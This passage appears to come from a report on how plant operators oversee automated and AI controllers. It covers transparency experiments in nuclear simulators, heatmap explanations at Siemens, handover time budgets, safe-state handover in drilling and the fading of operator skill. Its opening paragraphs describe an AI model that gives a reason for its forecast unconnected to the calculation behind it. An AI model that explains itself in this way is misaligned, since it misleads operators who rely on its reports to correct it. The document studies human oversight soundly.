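An explanation produced after a decision comes from a second calculation, which may not agree with the one that made the decision. Suppose engineers summarise a learned controller in ten readable rules that match its actions 98 per cent of the time. If the controller acts every 15 minutes, the rules will get its action wrong about 700 times a year. If most of those errors occur during disturbances, the rules will be least reliable when the operator needs them. The assistant that cited a boiler as the reason for a forecast based on the time of day has a worse version of this problem, because its explanation has no connection to the calculation.

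Engineers can test an assistant's explanation by replaying the case with one reading changed. If the assistant attributes its forecast to a boiler's falling output, they can feed the forecasting program a normal boiler reading. If the forecast stays the same, the explanation is false. If it changes, the boiler reading mattered, though other readings may have mattered more. These tests take time, so engineers should run them before a system enters service and after each retraining, not during an upset.

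During an upset, the operator can often check the advice against the process, which is more useful than relying on the adviser's explanation. If an adviser reports a leak, the operator can see whether the mass balance supports the report. This only works for claims about the state of the plant. A process display cannot show whether a program has found the cheapest settings for a distillation column, so operators still face the monitoring task that Bainbridge called impossible.

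Mussi and colleagues object to simple explanations for a different reason. They argue that people who receive one still have to trust it blindly, so an AI system should also let them explore how it behaves. In a quiet hour, an operator could ask what the controller would do if the inflow rose to 35 cubic metres an hour, and so learn how it responds before such a change happens. The answers should come from running the actual controller in a simulation, because a written summary of its behaviour could be wrong in the ways already described.

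### How much to show

An operator may be responsible for 300 control loops. If each loop displayed three lines about its goals, reasons and predictions, the operator would have 900 constantly changing lines to read. Skraaning and colleagues expect that showing everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload operators.

Leaving information out of a display can also mislead operators. Vicente and Rasmussen describe experiments outside industry in which people used a diagram to judge the possible causes of a failure. When the diagram left out some causes, people tended to overlook them, and technical experts did no better than novices. In a study of management decisions, people with a deliberately incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram. A partial display can therefore make an operator more confident that nothing else is wrong.

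The clearest case of deliberately hidden automation comes from aviation. Boeing fitted its 737 MAX with software that automatically pushed the nose down if the aircraft climbed too steeply, and left it out of the pilots' manual. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots fought a system they had no way to understand. But Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that all automation should be visible. Electronic stability control in cars prevents skids and saves many lives without showing drivers how it works. One difference is that drivers are not expected to take over its work, whereas the pilots were the only backup when Boeing's software went wrong. An operator who has to step in when a controller fails needs to know at least that it exists, what it is doing and how to stop it.

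For AI that nobody can fully understand, Skraaning and colleagues suggest aiming for "attainable comprehension", in which operators get a simplified account of the system that is good enough to justify relying on it. They found no established method for designing such an account. It would have to be simple without being false, and explanations made after the fact tend to fail at this.

The screen could also change what it shows according to the situation. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, propose this for people who supervise autonomous ships, with software that estimates the operator's mental load and decides what to explain and when. Öberg (2026), in *When Interfaces Adapt*, is more cautious. After interviewing eight operators about displays for oil and gas plants, she recommends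 limited, predictable changes that leave things in their usual places and keep the operator in control of the screen. Her caution seems right for a control room, because experienced operators rely on finding each reading in its usual place and can't do so if the screen rearranges itself during an emergency. Software that decides what the operator sees also adds another piece of automation that can fail.

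The abstraction hierarchy reduces the load without hiding anything permanently, because operators can watch a few balances and open the details when one looks wrong. But small faults don't show up in summaries. On a site that takes in and sends out 1,000 cubic metres an hour through meters with 1 per cent errors, the overall balance has a standard deviation of about 14 cubic metres an hour, so a leak of 10 would be too small to detect from it. The computer therefore has to check each tank's balance separately and alert the operator to any tank that fails the check.

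## Does showing the automation's workings help operators?

The most realistic tests of displays that show the automation's workings took place in nuclear plant simulators. Operators did better when displays showed what small automatic devices were doing, but not when extra displays tracked a program that was running the plant for them.

### Making small devices visible

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. Two concerned automation of single components, such as controllers, interlocks and protections, which act on their own. An ordinary display may show only the result of their actions.

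van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe what the experimenters added. Marks beside the components on the process displays showed when automation was acting on them. Separate displays let operators examine a controller or program in detail, and spoken and visual messages reported what the automation had done.

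Crews with these additions responded faster to both minor and major upsets. They also noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals (such as completing every step of a start-up) and found the work less complex. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency can make up for the harm done by hidden automation at this level, such as the level controller that masked the tank's leak.

The results for situation awareness were less consistent. In one experiment, the messages identified the failed equipment but not the cause, and operators' ratings of their own awareness did not change. In the other, ratings rose when spoken messages also gave the cause. For example, such a message might be "the pump has stopped because its oil pressure fell" instead of just "the pump has stopped." But naming the cause also does part of the diagnosis for the operator, so the improvement may come from decision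 support as much as from transparency. Operators' ratings can also differ from what they actually know.

### Watching a program run the plant

The third experiment appears to be the 2009 start-up experiment described earlier, in which automation carried out the procedures by itself and the crew stepped in when something failed. With less transparency, operators had to work out what the program was doing from the process readings. The more transparent version gave them two extra displays showing the current part of the sequence, upcoming actions, past activity and any alerts.

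The extra displays showing the automation's workings made no difference to situation awareness, workload or the goals that crews achieved. Crews noticed fewer deviations in the process and checked the plant's readings less often when they had the displays.

van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators had trouble watching both the process and the program, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Skraaning and colleagues also cite the 2009 experiment as evidence that showing automation's workings can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

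Displays that show the automation's workings could delay operators in noticing deviations elsewhere. Suppose an operator makes 12 checks a minute and goes through 60 readings in turn, checking each one every five minutes. If the new displays take up a third of the checks, the operator checks each reading only every seven and a half minutes, and a deviation that starts at a random moment goes unseen for 3.75 minutes on average instead of 2.5. A mark beside a valve takes much less attention because the operator is already looking there.

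The extra displays also showed more about the program than about the plant. A list of completed steps can be correct while a valve is stuck, much as the light at Three Mile Island correctly showed that the valve had been commanded to close when it was in fact stuck open. Operators who see the list advancing may feel less need to check the equipment. These crews made fewer checks and missed more deviations, which suggests that the list did not give them the same information as the checks.

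The three experiments cannot show which of these explanations is right, because the start-up experiment differed from the other two in the kind of automation, the location of the information, the work left to the crew and the measure of awareness. To separate these influences, researchers could keep the same start-up program but show its next action beside the valve it is about to move. If crews then did better, the separate displays would be the main problem.

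### What this means for AI agents

Skraaning and Jamieson advise developers not to assume that the benefits for single components extend to automation that works as an agent. The start-up program was easier to display accurately because its designers knew the sequence in advance. An AI agent may choose each step as it goes, and its stated reasons may not match how it made the choice. The operator would then have to watch both the plant and the agent, and judge whether the agent's explanation was true.

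A record of actions also leaves many questions unanswered. Saghafian and colleagues cite a review that lists questions users should be able to ask: why the system did one thing and not another, when it fails, when they can trust it and how they can correct its errors. For the start-up program, the most useful addition might have been a warning that it could not detect a certain kind of valve failure.

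In their 2020 report, Skraaning and colleagues conclude that research does not yet provide a sufficient basis for designing transparent automation. They know of no substitute for testing a design with people in realistic conditions. A test of a new display that shows an AI agent's workings should include crews who use the same agent without the display, and measure how well both groups notice trouble in the plant. If the test measures only how well operators understand the agent, a display that makes them worse at their main job could pass.

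### Seventeen experiments, mostly outside industry

van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published from 2000 to January 2021 that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. They found 17, and the pattern across them was fairly favourable:

| Outcome | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Improved or unchanged in the nine studies that measured it |
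| Workload | Higher in two studies, otherwise unchanged or lower |
| Accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones | Better in three studies, worse in none |
| Response time | Shorter in several studies, longer in one |

Both increases in workload suggest that extra information takes time to absorb. In one study, people looked at the display for longer. In the other, they rated the work as more physically demanding, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading.

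The benefits of transparency depended on the person's task. In six studies, people judged the automation's proposals, and transparency tended to help them judge correctly without adding to their workload. In five, people supervised automation and could take over. These results were also mostly positive, with the nuclear start-up as the main exception. In the other six, people only watched, and the results showed no clear pattern, partly because most of these studies did not measure performance. Information about automation may be most useful to people who can use it to make a decision. This would fit Endsley and Kiris's finding about passive watching.

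The review provides little additional evidence about plants. Nine of the 17 studies were military, and Skraaning and Jamieson's was the only nuclear one. Twelve used participants who were not experts in the work, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Because the studies reported their statistics in such different ways, van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate an average effect, so the table shows how often transparency helped but not how much.

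The results also depended on the measure used. One study found that situation awareness improved when measured with SAGAT, which tests what people know, but not when people rated their own awareness. Eight of the 17 studies used the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, the checklist of goals, reasons and predictions described earlier. Skraaning and colleagues found that the model had weak or no effects on situation awareness, and wanted future tests to include a group without its displays.

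Later work on ships did involve professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and performance in this kind of work, but not workload. The 34 navigators had no other task, so the experiment did not test whether they could also look after a vessel.

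### Showing the process instead

An ecological display shows the balances and limits of the process itself. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested such displays in a simulated nuclear plant with licensed crews from an identical real plant. The displays covered only the part of the plant that turns steam into electricity, so the results come from the six turbine operators, one from each crew.

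Each operator worked with three kinds of display. One reproduced the plant's original wall panels on a screen, another improved on these with small trend lines and graphics, and the third was ecological. The alarm displays were the same throughout. Operators could handle three of the six scenarios by following a procedure, but no procedure solved the other three. A process expert awarded points for actions that specialists had agreed on beforehand, scoring the periods before and after the first alarm separately.

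The ecological displays gave operators a marked advantage in monitoring for events nobody had anticipated, but made no difference to the other tasks. Burns, Jamieson and colleagues analysed situation awareness in the same experiment and found that it was better with ecological displays than with traditional ones when operators could not rely on procedures, but not when procedures were available.

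This result supports Vicente and Rasmussen's claim that showing a plant's constraints helps operators deal with faults nobody foresaw. But Lau and colleagues had expected the greatest advantage in problem solving, whereas their performance measure showed it in noticing trouble before the first alarm. The sample of six operators was also very small, and the expert scoring them could presumably see which display each one was using.

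This experiment suggests a way around the difficulty in the start-up experiment, because a display of the process can help an operator catch a fault even if the information about the automation's workings is incomplete. However, it did not compare ecological displays with transparent automation.

### Factory workers and heatmaps

The best industrial evidence on explaining AI comes from product inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2021 experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Forty-eight workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience approved or rejected 200 circuit boards from pictures. Twenty-eight of the boards were defective, for example because a component was missing.

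The workers were randomly split into two groups. Both groups saw the same quality scores from an AI system, and a score below 90 suggested a defect. One group also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the board that the AI flagged as abnormal.

Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. It was 88.6 per cent for workers who saw only the AI's score and 96.3 per cent for those who also saw the heatmap. The AI alone reached 95.6 per cent, so workers who saw only the score would have done better by always following the AI. The heatmap also raised the share of defects that workers caught from 82 to 93 per cent, and both groups took about five seconds a board.

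In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for abnormal spots in 50 chest X-rays. The heatmap raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent because they raised fewer false alarms. They caught the same share of the spots with and without it.

The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong about five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. From these numbers and the rates at which people followed or overruled the AI, one can calculate the average number of mistakes each person made:

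| Group | Correct AI results overruled | Wrong AI results accepted | All mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Factory workers, score only | 12.7 of 195 | 0.7 of 5 | 13.4 |
| Factory workers, with heatmap | 2.7 of 195 | 0.2 of 5 | 2.9 |
| Radiologists, score only | 12.4 of 45 | 2.1 of 5 | 14.5 |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 8.1 of 45 | 2.5 of 5 | 10.5 |

Nearly all the improvement came from people overruling the AI less often when it was right. The factory workers also became better at catching its mistakes, but the experiment included only five wrong results, too few to show much about how they would handle a wider range of errors.

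### Why a circuit board is easier than a plant

A worker can check a heatmap at once because all the evidence is in the picture. If it marks an empty space where a component should be, the board is defective, and if it marks a speck of dust, the AI is probably wrong. In a plant, by contrast, an explanation might attribute a warning to a boiler's falling output, and the operator would have to look at other readings or phone a field operator to find out whether the boiler was involved.

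An industrial process also keeps changing while the operator decides, whereas a circuit board stays the same and a decision about one board does not affect the next. An operator who acts on a wrong diagnosis changes the process further. If an AI system wrongly reports a leak and the operator closes a valve, the readings that would have exposed the mistake may change too.

Defects were also common in the Siemens experiment, at 14 per cent of the boards, and the workers knew to look for them. Faults in a plant are much rarer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an explanation can help when people can quickly check it against what is in front of them, but it did not test whether operators would seek out and use explanations during an upset.

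### Better judgement or more agreement?

An explanation can raise accuracy simply by making people agree more with an AI system that is usually right. Researchers can detect this by comparing how often people follow correct advice with how often they follow wrong advice. The gap between the two rates widens if the explanation improves judgement, but both rates rise if it only increases agreement.

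With the heatmap, factory workers followed correct results more often (98.6 per cent, against 93.5 without it) and wrong results less often (3.1 per cent against 13.6). The gap between the two rates grew from about 80 percentage points to 96, so their judgement improved. The radiologists followed more of both, going from 72.4 to 82.1 per cent for correct results and from 42.3 to 49.2 per cent for wrong ones. Their gap hardly changed, from 30 points to 33, so the heatmap mostly made them agree with the results more often. They may have accepted more wrong results by chance, because that figure comes from only five images.

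Making people more likely to agree with an AI system is still useful when the system is usually right. If it gives 1,000 pieces of advice and 900 are correct, then at the radiologists' rates an explanation would lead people to overrule about 87 fewer correct pieces and accept seven more wrong ones, a net reduction of 80 mistakes. But if accepting wrong advice does more than about 13 times as much harm as overruling correct advice, the explanation does more harm than good. In a plant, an operator who wrongly dismisses advice may lose an hour's production, whereas one who follows a wrong diagnosis might disable the equipment that would have prevented an accident. A company should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately when it tests an explanation.

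Research outside industry also finds that transparency can help or hinder people. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation, moderately improved their speed and increased their situation awareness. It also made them depend more on the automation. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency usually helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but that in some studies people did worse because they became too inclined to agree with the advice. In medicine, the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found both good and bad effects from showing explanations or uncertainty.

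### Expertise and time

The heatmaps also helped people without factory experience. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, the heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as among the experienced workers. A person who knows what a complete board looks like can see that a marked component is missing. Operators probably need more knowledge to use an explanation of a plant's readings, because they have to judge whether the stated cause could produce them. The nuclear experiments cannot show how much more, because all the operators in them were licensed.

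The time available probably affects which kind of information is useful. Workers had about ten seconds for each board, which was enough to take in a coloured mark. The marks and spoken messages in the component experiments also needed little reading, and crews responded faster with them. Lists and paragraphs suit a quiet shift better, when an operator can study how an agent behaves. This comparison is tentative because none of these experiments gave operators the same explanation under different time limits.

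People also bring different expectations to the same display. In simulated nuclear emergency procedures, *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) compared automation that waited for consent with automation that acted unless someone objected. Participants' general trust in automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they used and rated these systems. The experiments varied how much the automation did, not how much it showed, but they suggest that the same explanation could persuade one operator and have little effect on another.

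In *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) proposed a framework for automating steam generator operation and tested it experimentally. To find out whether explanations help operators work with AI agents, researchers would need to keep the agent the same and vary what it shows to licensed operators. They should include several plausible wrong actions by the agent and a plant fault unrelated to it, because operators given a good explanation of the agent could respond better to its wrong actions and still miss the plant fault.

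## How can operators remain able to take over?

An operator who notices that an automatic system has made a mistake still has to correct it before it does harm. Whether a handover, the transfer of control from an automatic system to a person, can succeed depends on a time budget:

time before harm > time to notice + understand + decide + act + time for the process to respond

Timing starts at the first sign the operator could notice. It is easy to forget that a process can keep getting worse for several minutes after the operator has taken the right action.

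### Two ten-minute warnings

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and receives 1 cubic metre of liquid a minute. Its outlet blocks completely, and the switch that should close the inlet is out of service. An alarm sounds when the level reaches 3 metres, and the tank overflows at 4 metres. The tank can take another 10 cubic metres after the alarm, so the operator has ten minutes before it overflows.

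Elsewhere on the site, a reactor loses part of its cooling and will reach a dangerous temperature in ten minutes. The operator can open a second supply of cooling water, but the temperature goes on rising for four minutes afterwards because the water has to cool the steel before it can cool the contents. With plausible times for each step, the two budgets are:

| Minutes needed | Overfilling tank | Overheating reactor |
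|---|---:|---:|
| Notice | 1 | 1 |
| Understand | 3 | 4 |
| Decide | 1 | 1 |
| Act | 1 | 2 |
| Process responds | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 12 |

The warning is long enough for the tank but two minutes too short for the reactor. To save the reactor, the operator would have to finish acting within six minutes.

Even the tank is less safe than it looks, because six minutes is an average. If operators' times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two minutes, about one in 44 will take longer than ten minutes. An operator who has been supervising a learned controller may also need much longer than three minutes to understand the situation, since the manual operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process.

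Every remedy for a failed handover either lengthens the time available or shortens the time needed:

| Remedy | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|
| Predicting an alarm before it sounds | More time available |
| A larger tank or a slower process | More time available |
| Automation that moves the plant to a safe state | More time available |
| Fewer, better sorted alarms | Less time to notice |
| A display of balances, or a diagnosis aid | Less time to understand |
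| Regular practice | Less time to decide and act |
| A motorised valve instead of a hand valve | Less time to act |

A warning five minutes earlier would save the reactor, because the operator would have 15 minutes and needs 12. A diagnosis aid that cut the time to understand the problem from four minutes to one would also save it, because the operator would then need only nine of the ten minutes available. But if the aid's diagnosis is wrong, the operator may not find out until the temperature fails to fall, and by then nine minutes have gone. Shortening the time to understand is therefore riskier in a process that responds slowly, unless the operator can check the diagnosis without waiting for the result.

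Operators also need the means to act in the time they have. In Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, the Norwegian safety researcher Gunhild Sætren says that real control requires time, authority, situation awareness and the ability to intervene. An override button without these gives only the appearance of control. At Buncefield, the staff had more than two hours between the gauge freezing and the tank filling up, but they had no direct control over two of the three incoming pipelines.

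### A safe state instead of a sudden handover

Handover is hard in oil and gas drilling. The driller turns a long string of steel pipe with a bit at the end, and pumps fluid down it to carry away broken rock and control the pressure in the well. Most live measurements come from the top of the well, and very little data comes from the bottom (Cayeux, Daireaux and colleagues, 2021, *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling*). The driller and the automation therefore both have to infer what is happening thousands of metres below.

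Cayeux and colleagues work at NORCE, a Norwegian research institute, and developed a system that makes drilling decisions by itself. It looks for the series of actions with the lowest expected time to reach the target depth:

expected time = Σ *t*(*a*) + Σ *P*(*e*) × *m*(*e*)

Here *t*(*a*) is the time each action takes, *P*(*e*) the probability of an incident such as a stuck pipe, and *m*(*e*) the time needed to deal with it. Suppose fast drilling takes 40 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of a stuck pipe that would take 50 hours to free, so the expected time is 50 hours. Slower drilling takes 44 hours but has a 4 per cent chance of a stuck pipe, so its expected time is 46 hours and the system chooses it. In tests on a simulated rig, the system drilled aggressively when conditions were good and its estimates were fairly certain, and cautiously when conditions deteriorated.

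Before the driller has to step in, safe operating envelopes block commands that would exceed the limits of the machines or the well, and fault detection starts an automatic response when something goes wrong. If automatic recovery fails, the driller takes over. This arrangement is sensible, but it leaves the driller with the problems that the automation could not solve.

These earlier protections may prevent many handovers. DigiWells (2025), a Norwegian drilling research project, reports that a system for detecting incidents early has been used on more than 1,000 North Sea wells over about ten years. It puts the rate of technical sidetracks (new branches drilled around a section lost to a problem) in these wells at 9 per cent instead of 30. DigiWells does not explain where the 30 per cent comes from, and NORCE has an interest in the result because it commercialised the products through a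 company called Sekal.

When a handover is unavoidable, NORCE proposes Safe Mode Management, a method for controlling the change from autonomous to manual operation. In an article by Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, NORCE researcher Rodica Mihai explains that the automation first moves the operation to a temporary safe state, rather than stopping abruptly or handing the driller the whole problem at once. The driller can then work out what has happened before taking control.

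An abrupt stop can do damage of its own. If the pumps stop, for example, broken rock can settle around the pipe and trap it. A safe state might instead mean lifting the bit off the bottom of the well while fluid keeps circulating. The single time budget then becomes two:

- The automation must detect the problem and reach the safe state before harm occurs.
- The driller must notice, understand, decide and act, and the well must respond, before the safe state stops being safe.

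If a driller needs 12 minutes to take over but harm is five minutes away, a direct handover fails. If the automation can reach a safe state within one minute and hold it for 30, the driller has time to spare. However, a well does not stay safe indefinitely. Cayeux and colleagues warn that drilling too slowly can make the well unstable because it leaves exposed rock unprotected for too long.

The method also depends on the automation choosing a state that is safe for the actual problem. Continued pumping helps hold back fluid entering the well from the rock, but if the rock has fractured, pumping can force more drilling fluid into the cracks. A false sensor reading could make the automation choose the wrong state, and the driller might trust it because the screen shows it as safe.

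The conference programme *Drilling Automation* lists a technical paper on Safe Mode Management by researchers from NORCE, Sekal and the equipment maker National Oilwell Varco. Havtil describes what the method is meant to do but gives no measurements of how well drillers take over with it. A useful trial would have the same drillers handle the same faults with and without the safe state, and include some faults for which the automation picks the wrong safe state.

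### Three imagined failures

Mihai and her colleagues use three hypothetical scenarios to show how AI could contribute to a drilling incident. Havtil describes them only briefly, so the examples below fill in how each might unfold.

In the first scenario, an autonomous system makes drilling decisions in real time from uncertain data, and the driller sees too little of its reasoning to intervene in time. The system might estimate a 4 per cent chance of a stuck pipe when the true figure is 30 per cent, while the driller sees only that drilling is continuing at normal speed. If the system displayed its estimate and the uncertainty around it, the driller could compare the estimate with other signs, such as the pipe becoming harder to turn. Without that information, the driller can only begin to understand the problem once the pipe sticks.

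The second scenario is managed pressure drilling, in which equipment seals the top of the well and a valve on the returning fluid regulates the pressure. AI controls the pressure while an operator supervises. If the operator cannot see what the AI bases its decisions on, the operator's situation awareness suffers. For example, the AI might gradually close the valve because the flow meters show more fluid coming out than going in. The well may be taking in fluid from the rock, or a meter may have drifted. The leaking tank's controller similarly kept the level steady while the problem grew. A safe state would give the operator more time, but they would still need both flow readings and the valve's recent movements to tell the two causes apart.

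In the third, people plan a well with a tool based on a language model. The plan contains errors, and the users misunderstand the model's limitations. Suppose the plan sets too high a pressure limit for a weak layer of rock. Days later, the automation keeps the pressure within that limit, but the rock fractures. Safe Mode Management might not help here, because nothing would trigger a switch out of normal operation until the damage had begun. An engineer could best have caught the error before drilling, by checking the limit against measurements from nearby wells without time pressure.

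Mihai adds that drilling equipment comes from different suppliers, whose systems may assess the same situation differently because they use different data and models. She wants software to flag such disagreements. This would give the driller an early sign of trouble, though the driller would still have to decide which system was right.

### How quickly skill fades

A safe state gives the driller time, but the driller still needs the skill to use it. Bainbridge describes studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. When people stop practising, they first lose the finer parts of the skill, especially the sense of when and how far to move a control. An operator who has only supervised for years may therefore perform like a beginner. If the process then swings, the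 operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too large, and so takes longer both to understand the problem and to act.

Frank and Kluge (2018) measured this loss in three experiments with a simulated waste-water plant, each with 80 engineering students (*Is there one best way to support skill retention?*). In the first week, the students spent two hours learning to start the plant by setting valves and heaters in 13 ordered steps, each at the right moment. In the second week, three quarters of them had a refresher of about half an hour. In the third week, everyone had to start the plant without help.

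The refresher took one of three forms. The practice group started the plant four times with the manual. The skill-test group had one attempt from memory, after reading that a town's water supply depended on it. The rehearsal group did exercises such as putting the steps in order and finding errors, but never ran the plant. The average output on the first attempt in the third week, in litres of purified gas, was:

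| Start-up task | No refresher | Rehearsal | Skill test | Practice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed order of steps | 83 | 113 | 135 | 207 |
| Further steps that depend on a temperature | 19 | 1 | 160 | 106 |
| Two sequences at once | 44 | 157 | 159 | 294 |

The groups without a refresher had produced 337, 396 and 490 litres after training, so their output fell by 75 to 95 per cent in two weeks. These figures exaggerate the loss, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best attempt after training with the first attempt two weeks later. One wrong step could also reduce a student's output to zero, so the share of possible mistakes that students made is more informative. Without a refresher, that share rose from 11 to 53 per cent in the first experiment, from 25 to 67 in the second and from 27 to 64 in the third.

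Students without a refresher also became slower. The average start-up time rose from 96 to 152 seconds in the first experiment, from 144 to 231 in the second and from 119 to 224 in the third. In a time budget, that would lengthen the "act" step by roughly 60 to 90 per cent. The students also neglected a second task, checking the level of another tank. In the first experiment, they made an average of 1.9 of the three required checks after training, but only 0.3 two weeks later.

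Across all three experiments, students who had any refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice worked better than the skill test. But in the task whose steps depended on a temperature, refreshers overall made no significant difference to output or mistakes, and students who had only rehearsed produced almost nothing.

*Counteracting skill decay* (2014), which reports two earlier experiments by the same two researchers with 68 participants each, suggests why rehearsal can fail. Participants who practised or demonstrated the start-up kept their skill. Those who rehearsed it mentally or answered questions about it kept their knowledge of the procedure, but their skill declined moderately. An operator who can recite a procedure in an annual test may therefore still perform it badly.

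### From weeks to years

The students were beginners, and two weeks is short compared with the years an operator may go without seeing a particular fault. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) had already criticised earlier training research for testing people too soon. The gap between test intervals and plant conditions remains, although some studies are longer. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) covers 58 documents on complex skills, 16 of them about process industries. The experiments tested people after intervals ranging from less than a week to 156 weeks, with an average of 17 weeks.

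The review found that skill at fixed sequences with a definite beginning and end, such as starting a power plant, fades faster than skill at continuous tasks such as problem-solving. Experience slows the loss but does not prevent it. Start-up is therefore a poor task to leave to memory, and it is also among the rarest tasks in a large continuous plant.

Klostermann and colleagues report that repeated drill helped people retain a skill but not apply it to unfamiliar situations. Teaching them how the parts of a system affect one another helped with both. The researchers suggest that beginners drill first, because too much theory can overload them, and that experienced people spend more time learning how the system works. In an announcement by Ruhr University Bochum (2022), Klostermann says that even watching a video can help people recall a skill, and that less experienced staff gain more from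 practical exercises.

Some of the clearest evidence on how skills hold up after years without practice comes from outside industry. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes an experiment in which 465 male students practised keeping a marker on a moving target for either one hour or eight. The researchers tested them after gaps of up to two years. After two years, the eight-hour group did no better than the one-hour group. In another experiment, people with more training needed proportionately fewer attempts to regain their former level. Long initial training may therefore make later refreshers quicker, but a plant cannot count on it to replace them. A tracking task has little in common with diagnosing a refinery fault, so these results do not show how often an operator needs a refresher.

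### Three ways to keep in practice

The most direct way to preserve skill is to let operators run the real process by hand. Bainbridge suggested a short period in every shift. The loss in performance depends on how much better the automation is. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, the oil-services company SLB found that its autonomous system drilled 48 per cent faster than average manual operation. At that rate, one manual hour in a 12-hour shift would reduce the distance drilled by about 2.7 per cent. At Yokkaichi, where the learned controller reportedly used 40 per cent less of the steam in question than manual control, one manual hour per 12-hour shift would raise steam use by about 5.6 per cent. Both performance comparisons are the companies' own. A manager who finds the loss too great could schedule one manual shift a week instead.

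Manual operation gives operators a feel for the process under normal conditions, but they need a simulator to learn how to respond to faults such as a failed pump, because nobody would create a dangerous fault in a working plant for practice.

How realistic a simulator must be depends on the skill being taught. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that training fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic one. If operators must recognise a fault from changes over time, the simulator has to reproduce those changes. Shepherd (1992) likewise argues that a simulator should reproduce the task but need not look like the control room. He adds that few process plants can justify the cost of full-time instructors, because staff turnover is low, and that instructors who leave the control room gradually lose up-to-date knowledge of the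 plant.

No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to concentrate on general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the plant to provide intelligence. If a plant uses AI, its simulator should include the AI and let it fail in the middle of a task, so that operators practise taking over from it instead of starting with a plant already under manual control.

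A third possibility is adaptive automation, which changes how much it does according to the condition of the plant or the operator. Drilling Contractor (2024) argues for systems that shift tasks between the automation and the driller as conditions change, because otherwise the driller has to do all the adapting. Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues (2025), in *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations*, describe a petroleum system that first notifies the operator when the process approaches a limit. The operator can intervene while the process stays within a safe margin, but beyond that margin the system acts without waiting for the operator.

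The same idea could give operators practice. On the tank with a target of 2 metres, the operator might control the valve by hand while the level is between 1.5 and 2.5 metres, and the automation would take over outside that range. The tank would run slightly less efficiently but remain safe. But the operator would never practise at 2.9 metres with the level still rising, which is when a real handover would happen. Frequent changes of control also create a new source of error, because an operator can believe that a colleague or the automation is controlling the valve when neither is.

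| Method | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic manual operation | Lower output or efficiency | Teaches ordinary conditions only |
| Simulator practice | Equipment, instructors and time away from the plant | Cannot include unknown faults |
| Adaptive automation | More complex design and testing | The operator must always know who is in control |

The evidence is strongest for simulator practice, though it comes mainly from students and short intervals. The petroleum review by Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues describes designs and recommendations for adaptive automation, but no experiment that compares drillers working with and without it. A company that has to choose now could combine regular manual operation with simulator sessions on rare faults, since each gives operators practice that the other doesn't.

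### When there is no time to hand over

Some processes move too fast for any of this to help. For the tank, the time before an overflow is

*T* = *A* × Δ*h* / *q*

where *A* is the floor area, Δ*h* the height left and *q* the rate at which liquid accumulates. With 10 square metres, one metre and one cubic metre a minute, this gives the ten minutes in the earlier example. A narrow vessel with a floor area of half a square metre would overflow in 30 seconds. An operator who needs a minute just to notice the alarm cannot prevent that, however well trained.

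Bainbridge wanted automatic protection against failures that develop within seconds, because even an operator with a perfect picture of the process could not help if there was no warning. For slower failures that require more actions than one person can carry out in time, she proposed automating some of the actions and leaving the rest to a highly practised operator.

Engineers can also change the process to give operators more time. Making the narrow vessel 20 times larger would give them ten minutes instead of 30 seconds. But a larger vessel of flammable liquid can feed a larger fire, so an operator's failure may do more harm. A smaller vessel with an automatic shut-off may well be safer.

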